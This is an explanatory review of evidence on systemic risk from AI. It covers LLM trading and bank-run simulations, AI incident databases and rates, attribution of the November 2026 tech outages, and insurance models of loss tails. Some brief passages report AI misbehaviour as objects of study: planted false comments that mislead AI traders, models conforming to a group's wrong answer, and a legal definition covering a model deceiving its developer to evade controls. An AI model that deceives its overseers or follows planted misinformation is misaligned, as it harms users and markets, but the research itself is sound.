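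Spiro tested whether people act on the models' shared errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but Spiro found no significant influence after controlling for the human forecasts' movement towards the true outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy one.

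## Simulated markets and banks run by AI agents

A shared error does more damage when each agent's decision changes the conditions the others face. Selling lowers a price and may prompt more selling, and withdrawals use up the cash a bank needs for its remaining depositors. Claim B, that more agents or more capable ones raise a market's volatility or crash frequency by at least 10%, depends on this kind of interaction. Researchers have tested parts of it by letting language models trade or hold deposits in simulations.

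### A herding experiment repeated with AI traders

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy other traders, which can inflate a bubble. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested for herding in an experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

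In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They state in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. In each of eight periods, a computer picks one trader, carries out their trade and adjusts the price. A trader is herding if most earlier trades were purchases and they would buy after either signal.

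The experiment has two versions. In the first, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so ignoring the signal is never profitable. In the second, the pricing rule treats most trades as random and adjusts the price too little, so herding is sometimes profitable. The table includes the breakdown of human decisions from Hansen and Lee (2026), a revised version of the study.

| Decision | Finance professionals | AI agents |
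|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, first version | 4.9% | 0% |
| Herded, second version | 6.2% | 0% |

The professionals seldom herded either. They followed their signals less often, partly because they refused to trade, whatever the signal, in 12% of decisions in the first version and 17% in the second. The result is therefore only weak evidence that replacing people with AI would prevent bubbles.

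The AI agents avoided herding largely because they miscalculated. In one session, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. A trader with a bad signal should still have valued the asset at 83, because the earlier purchases suggested that others had received good signals. Claude 3.7 valued it at 30, as if nobody had traded, and chose to sell.

In the second version, the agents herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Firms that want profitable trading agents will probably train them to use this kind of information, and newer models may work it out without being told, so the low rate of herding may not last.

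Hansen and Lee used the observed decisions to simulate 100 trading periods. In the second version, agents told when herding is profitable brought the median gap between price and true value to zero faster than people or ordinary AI agents did, but the average gap did not reach zero. The final gap was at most 0.13 in three quarters of the simulations, but the largest was 99.99, meaning the price was almost completely wrong. In a few simulations, a wrong signal early on led agents to copy one another in the wrong direction.

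Another variation used red for good signals and green for bad ones. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If every trader in the market had used Claude 3.5, there would have been no herding, but they would all have made the same mistake.

### Traders who react alike to the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this kind of shared reaction by giving seven models 64 invented market situations with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They split each model's trades into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, so it pushes the price towards that value. The rest is non-corrective, such as extra buying because the price has been rising. Non-corrective trades can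 be sensible, but if all agents make the same ones, they don't cancel out.

The non-corrective parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Capability and whether the same company made both models together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on how capability was measured. Having the same maker had no clear effect by itself. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of the non-corrective part by only about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

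This is suggestive evidence for the capability part of claim B, but it has two weaknesses. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of them. Correlation can also rise because better models answer less erratically. The risk depends on the correlation multiplied by the variance, and Ross and colleagues report that product only for the whole group, so they don't show that it grows with capability.

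They measured the effect on prices in a separate experiment, a simulated market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. AI agents, which received a noisy estimate of this value, traded alongside "noise traders" that placed random orders. Each simulation used one AI model, and the researchers varied the share of traders that were AI agents.

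As the share of AI traders rose, the average distance between price and true value fell for all three models tested. With only AI traders, the distance was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this result does not support the idea that capability itself destabilises prices. The comparison was with random traders, so it is also weak evidence of what would happen if AI replaced professionals.

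Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round. The comments were ordinary market chatter in one condition, while in the other all eight wrongly said that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. With ordinary chatter, every trade the AI agents made pushed the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 42% to 68% of their trades did, depending on the model. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in markets with only noise traders.

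These findings are compatible with those of Hansen and Lee because the two studies measured different behaviour. Hansen and Lee tested for herding by giving traders separate private signals and measuring whether they abandoned them to follow the crowd, whereas Ross and colleagues tested for correlated behaviour by giving every trader much the same information and measuring whether they reacted alike. If a hundred agents read the same false report and each independently decides to sell, the price falls without any herding.

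Claim B is about volatility, which pricing error doesn't measure. Volatility rose with the AI share under both kinds of comments, even though ordinary chatter left prices closer to the true value than noise traders did. Some of that rise was probably useful, because when an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120, an accurate price has to jump too, while a market of random traders may barely respond. A fair test of claim B would have to separate price swings that follow real news from those that don't. Ross and colleagues don't do this, and they give no percentage to compare with the claim's 10% threshold.

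*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a more direct example of instability. In its simulation, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The simulation does not measure how many real trading agents follow that rule.

### Bank runs among AI depositors

A bank run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated this with 15 AI depositors and one bank over 12 rounds. The depositors together held 15 units of money. The bank had 1.125 units in cash and the rest in long-term assets, which lost value if it sold them early. If the bank survived, depositors who stayed to the end would receive 1.114 for each unit.

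In each round, the depositors saw the bank's finances and the total withdrawals from the previous round, but they could not communicate. Each gave a probability of withdrawing, which the program used to decide at random whether they withdrew. Fu and colleagues ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). Under the simulation's rules, depositors could withdraw about 8.5 of the 15 units before the bank became insolvent, so these failures required large withdrawals.

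In a second simulation, eight lenders decided over seven rounds whether to demand repayment from a company or extend their loans. The company defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, and in 26 of those 29 it defaulted before its first assets had matured. Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for participants to commit to staying.

| Arrangement | Bank failures in 35 runs | Company defaults in 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
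| None | 27 | 29 |
| Bank or company pays those who commit | 16 | 17 |
| Bank or company asks for unpaid commitments | 10 | 13 |
| Depositors or lenders form a coalition | 9 | 15 |

Part of this improvement arises simply because committed money can't leave while the commitment lasts. But commitments also seem to have reassured those who had not committed. With coalitions available, uncommitted depositors gave a withdrawal probability of around 20%, while without any arrangement the figure rose towards 53%. Paying for commitments worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the debts of the bank or company.

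Success was most strongly associated with early commitments. When more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, because cautious models may have been both slower to commit and quicker to withdraw. Participants in the new arrangements also received some information sooner than participants without them.

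The results don't show whether AI makes bank runs more likely, because no human depositors played the same game. They also vary widely between models. Without commitments, the bank failed in all five trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but survived every trial with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But in the lending game, DeepSeek failed every trial and Sonnet succeeded in three out of five. Neither game shows a consistent link between capability and stability.

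### Panic that spreads between banks

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used language models to stand in for human depositors. They modelled the American bank failures of 2023 with three banks: Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Each had 50 depositors, played by GPT-4.1 mini, and the main simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each round, depositors saw their bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and posts from people they were linked to, then decided whether to withdraw and could write a post. Rajan and Ruaño based the links on Twitter activity during the crisis.

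They first compared the model with people in a laboratory experiment who chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return. As the first bank became more fragile, the model shifted towards the safer one, as people had done, but its choices varied less than theirs. This supports using the model to predict the direction of people's responses more than the size of a run.

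In the main simulation, Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed and the regional bank survived, as in 2023. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the stress at the two that failed and set a different failure threshold for each bank, which weakens this match as evidence. They learned more by switching the routes of contagion on and off, with 20 simulations for each combination.

| Routes switched on | Simulations in which First Republic failed |
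|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News spreading between banks | 5% |
| Links between depositors | 5% |
| Depositors with accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Links and shared depositors | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Links and shared depositors together caused far more failures than the sum of their separate effects. A regulator who tested each one separately could therefore miss most of the danger.

Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point when the strength of news spreading between banks reaches about 0.10, above which First Republic usually fails. Their other figures don't fit a sharp threshold. With links and shared depositors at their estimated strength, the bank failed in 65% of simulations even when no news spread. At a news strength of 0.15, it failed in only 35% to 55% of simulations, depending on the settings.

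Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave much the same results, including the tipping point. The contagion therefore comes mainly from the network and the banks' finances rather than the language model's reasoning. The study adds little direct evidence on claim B because its AI depositors represent people and it includes no comparison of the system with and without AI.

### What a simulated failure rate means

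Unlike historical records, simulations let researchers rerun the same market with a single change. Comparing the runs can show that a mechanism works under stated conditions, or that a safeguard moves the point at which a system fails. Ross and colleagues kept the other rules the same, so they could attribute the larger pricing errors to the false comments.

Fu and colleagues deliberately set their parameters near the point where cooperation could either succeed or fail, so the 77% failure rate is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. They also tested four of the models under more favourable conditions, and the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on one exact setting, but how often it would occur in real banking is unknown.

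The same problem affects the false comments. Suppose a market of AI traders has half the pricing error of a market of noise traders on ordinary days, but six times the error on days when everyone sees the same false report. AI traders would then reduce the average error as long as such days made up less than about 9% of the total, but they would still make the worst days much worse. A simulation can estimate the error on each kind of day, but estimating how often the false-report days occur requires evidence from real markets.

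### Whether agents copy each other more under stress

Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents defer to one another more under stress. This is the most important untested assumption, and none of these simulations isolates the effect. Hansen and Lee's traders faced no crisis. In the study by Fu and colleagues, withdrawals weakened the bank, so a depositor who withdrew after seeing others do so may have been responding to the bank's finances instead of copying them. Rajan and Ruaño's standard instructions for a single bank told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many others had, so some of the copying was built into the experiment.

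The closest evidence comes from outside finance. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of cases, or 17.4% when told that they and the other participants were AI assistants. They conformed more on tasks they found harder, and a crisis may also present agents with harder decisions, so the assumption is plausible. But asking the models to reason step by step cut the 13.3% rate to 6.7%, so capable trading agents may copy much less often than these rates.

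A bank-run simulation could test the assumption directly. Researchers would simulate a healthy bank and a weak one, and vary the withdrawal figures shown to depositors while keeping each bank's finances fixed. If the same rise in other depositors' withdrawals changed more decisions at the weak bank than at the healthy one, deference would have risen under stress.

### A test in live markets

The most useful test of claim B itself would compare the volatility of two groups of similar shares after AI agents start trading only one group. Assigning shares to the groups at random would help rule out other explanations, such as agents choosing shares that were already volatile. Under claim B, volatility in the AI group would rise by at least 10% relative to the other group. A second trial could test the effect of capability by upgrading the agents in one group. Crashes are rare, so a test of their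 frequency would take much longer.

AI service outages offer an easier but less reliable test. Hansen and Lee cite research that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' use of it affects trading. If AI use raises volatility by 10%, prices should be noticeably less volatile during outages than in comparable hours. But heavy demand on a volatile trading day might cause an outage, and many affected users would be people seeking advice, not autonomous agents.

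Regulators could also measure how closely AI agents' trades move together. The standard herding measure, by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, compares the proportion of traders buying one share with the proportion buying across the market, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If half of all trades are purchases but eight of ten agents buy one share, the gap is 30 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points, so the herding score is about 18.

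None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) had applied such measures to live trading by AI agents. Doing so would require order records that show which trades an AI agent decided on. Comparing calm days with sharp falls would then show whether agents' trades become more alike under stress. To tell whether agents were copying each other or reacting to the same news, regulators would also need to know what each agent had seen before it traded.

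## What incident records say about how often AI causes harm

Simulations can show how a failure might spread, but estimating how often AI causes harm requires records of real events. Several public databases collect these records, mostly from news reports.

### How the databases collect and group cases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups reports about the same event into one entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the database's definition of an incident with those in other databases and laws. The database's definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry may concern an unproven accusation or a near miss.

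The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects reports from news media around the world in near real time. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classifies potential dangers as hazards.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, sorts them into the domains and subdomains of MIT's risk repository, and adds severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a copy of the tracker from 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 (38%) concern malicious actors, 314 (21%) concern failures or limitations of AI systems, and 24 (2%) concern socioeconomic or environmental harm.

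The OECD monitor is several times as large. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,027 of its entries, along with 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from AIAAIC, a repository that also covers algorithms and automation. They did not remove duplicates across the databases, so their 9,705 entries cover fewer events than that.

### Why a count is not a rate

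The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of uses times the harm per use times the share of harms that someone reports. If use doubles, harm per use halves, and journalists report three times as large a share of harms, the count triples even though the total harm is unchanged.

Only a small share of AI harms is reported, and the coverage is uneven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse ones. Slow systemic harms, such as a gradual loss of trust, may therefore never appear in these databases.

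Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use for one type of conversation, in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning those entries | 1 | 3 |
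| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |

The raw OECD count rose almost tenfold, but most of the entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and mental health. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7 while the total number of conversations tripled, so the estimated harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

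Those percentages are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took figures that OpenAI published for ChatGPT's answers in "challenging" conversations and applied them to every conversation on the subject and to other companies' chatbots. The downward trend is more believable but still uncertain. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one trend was too small to classify.

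### One count, three rates

Even if incident records include every case of harm, the rate depends on the denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose a model shared by twenty lenders wrongly rejects 60 applicants in each of two years, and all the cases are recorded. In the second year, customers send the model twice as many questions but apply for half as many loans. The rate of wrongful rejections therefore halves per question but doubles per loan application.

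| Denominator | Number in year 1 | Cases per million | Number in year 2 | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2 million | 30 | 2.4 million | 25 |
| Queries | 50 million | 1.2 | 100 million | 0.6 |
| Loan decisions | 300,000 | 200 | 150,000 | 400 |

The rate per query halves while the rate per decision doubles. The rate per decision is the one that matters to an applicant, since most queries are harmless questions about opening hours or interest rates. The rate per query is useful to compare with the failure rates developers measure before release.

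In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) describes the same difficulty in hospitals. The denominator could be every output of an AI system, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient encounter in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so the choice of denominator could change the incident rate enormously.

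Self-driving cars are the main exception to the lack of reliable harm rates, because regulators know both the number of crashes and the miles driven. In recruitment, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. Santoro also points out that an accurate rate doesn't show whether AI caused the harm. Patients sometimes do badly after an AI-assisted decision for unrelated reasons, so researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors used AI with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

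### Whether a few incidents cause most harm

Claim C is that the most costly 5% of incidents account for more than half of the total loss. The study by Giudici and colleagues looks relevant because it applies measures of concentration to the MIT tracker's severity ratings. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Direct, indirect and inferred harm are rated separately, so there are 30 ratings per incident and nearly 45,000 in total.

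Economists use the Gini index to measure income inequality. Giudici and colleagues extend it to several dimensions and apply it to the number of incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5. Environmental harm has the highest score on their main index, 0.461, followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical harm (0.438) and democracy (0.420). Malicious content has the lowest, 0.359.

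These scores measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels, not how unevenly harm is spread across incidents. If every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the score would be 0.462, almost exactly the score for environmental harm. A second measure in the study, which rises as ratings become more severe, is lowest for environmental harm in all three sets of ratings. Among direct harms, it is highest for malicious content. The high concentration score for environmental harm therefore means that nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it.

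The index would also be 0.462 if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe, because it ignores the order of the levels. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't indicate greater severity, but they suggest it may help identify harms that deserve closer examination. That seems a poor way to set priorities, since it puts environmental harm first even though the tracker contains hardly any serious cases of it.

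The ratings are ordinal, so they rank incidents but don't show how far apart the levels are. An analyst can use them to find the median rating or count the incidents rated 4 or above. But adding up the ratings requires an assumption about how much worse each level is than the one below, and claim C depends on adding up losses.

The ratings for direct financial harm show how much this assumption matters. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. If the ratings from 1 to 5 stood for losses of 1 to 5 units, the worst 5% of incidents would account for at most 21% of the total loss, and claim C would be false. If each level above 1 were a hundred times as costly as the one below, the ten incidents rated 5 would account for at least 75% of the total loss, and the claim would be true.

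It is also unclear whether a rating of 1 means a small loss or none. One incident involving aeroplane passengers and crew is rated 4 for physical harm and 1 for malicious content, which suggests that a 1 can mean no harm of that kind. If so, the test would exclude most of the 1,166 incidents, because claim C covers only incidents with a known loss.

This first evidence does not settle claim C. Very severe financial ratings are rare, which is consistent with the claim, but testing it properly requires data on monetary losses.

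### The outages of November 2026

Any count of incidents also depends on which events people attribute to AI. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its own outage.

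The NSA outage had one indirect connection with AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language that many websites rely on. Organisations were hurrying to install fixes before criminals could exploit the flaws, and a hurried fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to this rush. Some of the agency's systems did not restart as expected after it patched them in response to the PHP alert.

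The cause of the bank outages is less settled. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said botched patches for AI-discovered flaws were linked to those outages too, but JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Both could be right, since a patch can introduce a bug.

Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) also gives the patching explanation, but its headline is much stronger. An editor or program relying on the headline might record that an AI system failed, although the article describes ordinary systems that failed after people updated them.

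A record may also need revision when better information arrives. The FAA outage grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, but the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the first detailed explanation only on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician in Arkansas had forced through a router installation on a flawed fibre optic line. This flooded the network with messages and disrupted radar and communications at 17 air traffic control centres. The outage was a clear case of contagion, but Bedford's account gave AI no role in it.

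A risk analyst should therefore record each outage separately, distinguish its immediate cause from any role AI played, and note who attributed the outage to that cause and when. With the information available in early December, the analyst could code the five main outages as follows.

| Outage | Reported cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 11 November | Hidden defect in a network fix | None, according to Microsoft |
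| FAA, 13 November | Router installed on a flawed line | None in the FAA's account |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Possibly indirect, unconfirmed |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown |
| NSA, 17 November | Patching after the PHP alert | Indirect, according to Clayton |

On present evidence, none of these belongs in a count of AI malfunctions. The NSA outage might still qualify as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which includes harm that the use of AI causes indirectly. It should go into a separate category, measured as a rate per urgent patch. An estimate of AI's overall effect would also have to subtract the attack damage that the patches prevented.

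ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Clayton told lawmakers these were "separate service outages". Separate outages can still have a common cause. If the same alert led the NSA and several banks to rush out fixes, their failures were correlated even though nobody coordinated them. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had fully explained the outages, so a common cause remains a hypothesis.

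A cluster of large outages is weak evidence that they are connected. If large outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, five or more would fall in the same week about 0.4% of the time, or roughly twice in ten years. Journalists also look harder for more outages after the first few, which makes a cluster seem larger.

### Reporting that would produce rates

Current laws will do little to fill these gaps. The AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. But Mengesha and colleagues note that EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and very serious events, and doesn't require public disclosure either.

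The most useful change would be for companies to report exposure, meaning how many queries each product and model version answered and how many decisions it influenced each quarter. Regulators could then calculate incident rates, as they do for self-driving cars, and see whether a rate changed after an update.

Incident reports need a consistent way to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If one faulty update affects 60,000 loan decisions at twenty lenders, a database could record 1 incident, 20 or 60,000. To help measure systemic risk, it should record all three numbers, along with the shared cause and when each lender's system failed. Analysts could then estimate how often the lenders fail together.

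Random audits could show how much harm goes unreported. If auditors find 20 harmful errors in 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, while the companies' reports imply only 2 per 10,000, about 90% of harmful errors are missing from the reports. Automatic monitoring alone would not catch all the unreported harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

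Serious harm may be so rare that even complete reports yield only a few cases a year. Near misses, such as an error that staff catch in time, are more common and can make estimates of how often serious harm occurs more precise. Other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. California's definition includes one kind of event that need not have caused harm, in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

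Suppose staff at the lenders catch 196 dangerous errors in a year. If trials with planted errors show that staff catch 98% of them, about four more errors probably reached customers, even if none made the news. An estimate based on about 200 errors typically varies by chance by about 7% from year to year, compared with 50% for a direct count of four. But the estimate is accurate only if the 98% is accurate. Staff may catch a much smaller share of errors on a day when a faulty update produces thousands at once, so the trials should include days like that.

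## Modelling the size of losses

The price of insurance against AI incidents depends on both how many occur and how much each one costs. Insurers therefore estimate one distribution for the number of incidents in a year and another for the cost of a single incident, then combine the two by simulation.

### Building a yearly loss distribution

The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw the number of events in one year, usually from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate.
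2. Draw a cost for each event.
3. Add up the costs.
4. Repeat for many simulated years, perhaps 100,000.

If there are two events a year on average, about 14% of the simulated years have no events and no loss. Another year might have three events that cost $1.2 million, $1.8 million and $40 million, for a total of $43 million. The 100,000 yearly totals form the impact distribution for a year, and about 1,000 of them lie above the 99% value at risk.

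Good incident records help with step 1, but the tail of the loss distribution depends mostly on step 2, where the analyst has to choose the shape of the cost distribution, including for costs larger than any on record.

### Lognormal and Pareto costs

With a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. This suits losses that result from several factors multiplied together, such as the number of customers affected, the length of the fault and the cost per hour. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

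P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. When x doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls to a quarter if α is 2, but only to a half if α is 1.

If m is $1 million, one event in 1,000 costs more than $1 million × 1,000^(1/α), which is about $32 million when α is 2 and $1 billion when α is 1. Typical losses are much closer, with medians of $1.4 million and $2 million respectively. The table also includes a lognormal distribution with the same median and 1-in-10 loss as the Pareto distribution with α = 1.

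| Share of events that cost more | Pareto, index 2 | Lognormal | Pareto, index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 10 | $3.2 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $37 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $32 million | $97 million | $1 billion |

The lognormal and the heavier Pareto distributions agree on everyday losses but differ by a factor of ten for a 1-in-1,000 loss. For an insurer with two events a year, the largest event in the worst 1% of years costs at least $14 million if the Pareto index is 2 and at least $199 million if it is 1.

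Analysts can also use one shape for ordinary losses and another for the largest. For losses above a high threshold, the usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. For a Pareto-type tail, ξ equals 1/α. Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare model failures, shows that this formula fits the far tail of a wide range of distributions. But only losses above the threshold help to estimate ξ, and there may be few of them. Of 100 losses from the Pareto distributions in the table, about ten would exceed $10 million if α were 1, and about one if α were 2.

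### What a short record can show

Suppose an insurer has five recorded losses and wants to know whether the tail index is 1 or 2. Such a record contains no loss above $10 million 95% of the time if the index is 2 and 59% of the time if it is 1, so the absence of a large loss is weak evidence of a light tail. Choosing the index that makes the five amounts more probable works better, but this method is still wrong 27% of the time when the true index is 1 and 18% of the time when it is 2.

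With 20 losses these error rates fall to about 7% and 5%, though this calculation assumes that the record is complete, that costs follow a Pareto distribution exactly and that the index has only two possible values. Distinguishing an index of 1.0 from one of 1.2 would take more than a hundred losses. The difference matters because the average loss is $6 million at 1.2 and infinite at 1.0.

Dividing the losses into tenfold bands shows why the average is infinite at an index of 1 or below. At an index of 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as likely and ten times as large, so they also add $2.3 million, as does every band after that, and the sum grows without limit. Below an index of 1, each band adds more than the one before. At an index of 2, the bands add $1.8 million, $0.18 million, $0.018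 million and so on, and the average converges to $2 million.

Real losses can't exceed what the world has to lose, so when a model has an infinite mean, the average in practice depends on the largest loss the analyst thinks possible. Nobody has data on where to set that cap. At a tail index of 1, capping losses at $1 billion gives an average of $7.9 million, and capping them at $100 billion gives $12.5 million.

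Insurers avoid much of this problem by limiting what they pay. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the expected payout on an AI agent's task as

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer bears. S is the cost of the event, D is the deductible that the customer pays first, and C is the limit. Take a 1% chance of a claim, a deductible of $1 million, a limit of $10 million, no doubt about the cause and no further share for the customer. The expected payout is about $9,100 if the index is 2 and $24,000 if it is 1. An insurer can live with that much uncertainty by charging the higher price. The loss above the limit doesn't disappear, though, and anyone estimating the harm to society has to count it.

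Xu and colleagues write that closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. They tested their pricing method on a simulated portfolio whose losses came from written rules rather than insurers' payments.

### Borrowing distributions from similar processes

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes splitting a process into stages and giving each stage a distribution of costs or delays. Where AI takes over a stage and no AI data exist, the analyst adjusts a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process, such as older warehouse machinery. A simulation then compares versions of the process with no AI, with AI at some stages and with AI throughout.

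The adjustment can be a mixture. The stage behaves like the older machinery with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε, it fails in a way the machinery never did, and the delay follows a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail until data are available.

Perrier's example is an invented supply chain with three stages.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, rarely |
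|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Errors with a standard deviation of 15% | Standard deviation of 10% | Error from a separate lognormal distribution |
| Picking goods in the warehouse | 10 time units on average | 8 on average | Very long delay from a Pareto distribution |
| Delivery | About 3 time units on average | About 2.4 on average | Delay from a separate Weibull distribution |

Perrier sets the rare case at about 2% for forecasting and picking. The stages also affect each other, since a bad forecast slows the picking, and Perrier models this in two ways. A copula joins the separate distributions into one with a chosen amount of correlation. A Markov chain moves the process between states such as "operational", "minor failure" and "major failure", with probabilities that depend only on the current state. These are the results at the 95% level, in the example's own units:

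| Version | Copula: value at risk | Copula: expected shortfall | Markov chain: value at risk | Markov chain: expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| AI at all three stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

Full use of AI worsens the average of the worst 5% of outcomes by 25% with the copula and 62% with the Markov chain. It lowers the value at risk by 29% with the copula but raises it by 82% with the Markov chain. A manager who looked only at value at risk could therefore approve or reject the change depending on a modelling choice made without data. The effect on the mean also differs between the methods. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean outcome, but with the Markov chain it rises from 39.6 to 43.9.

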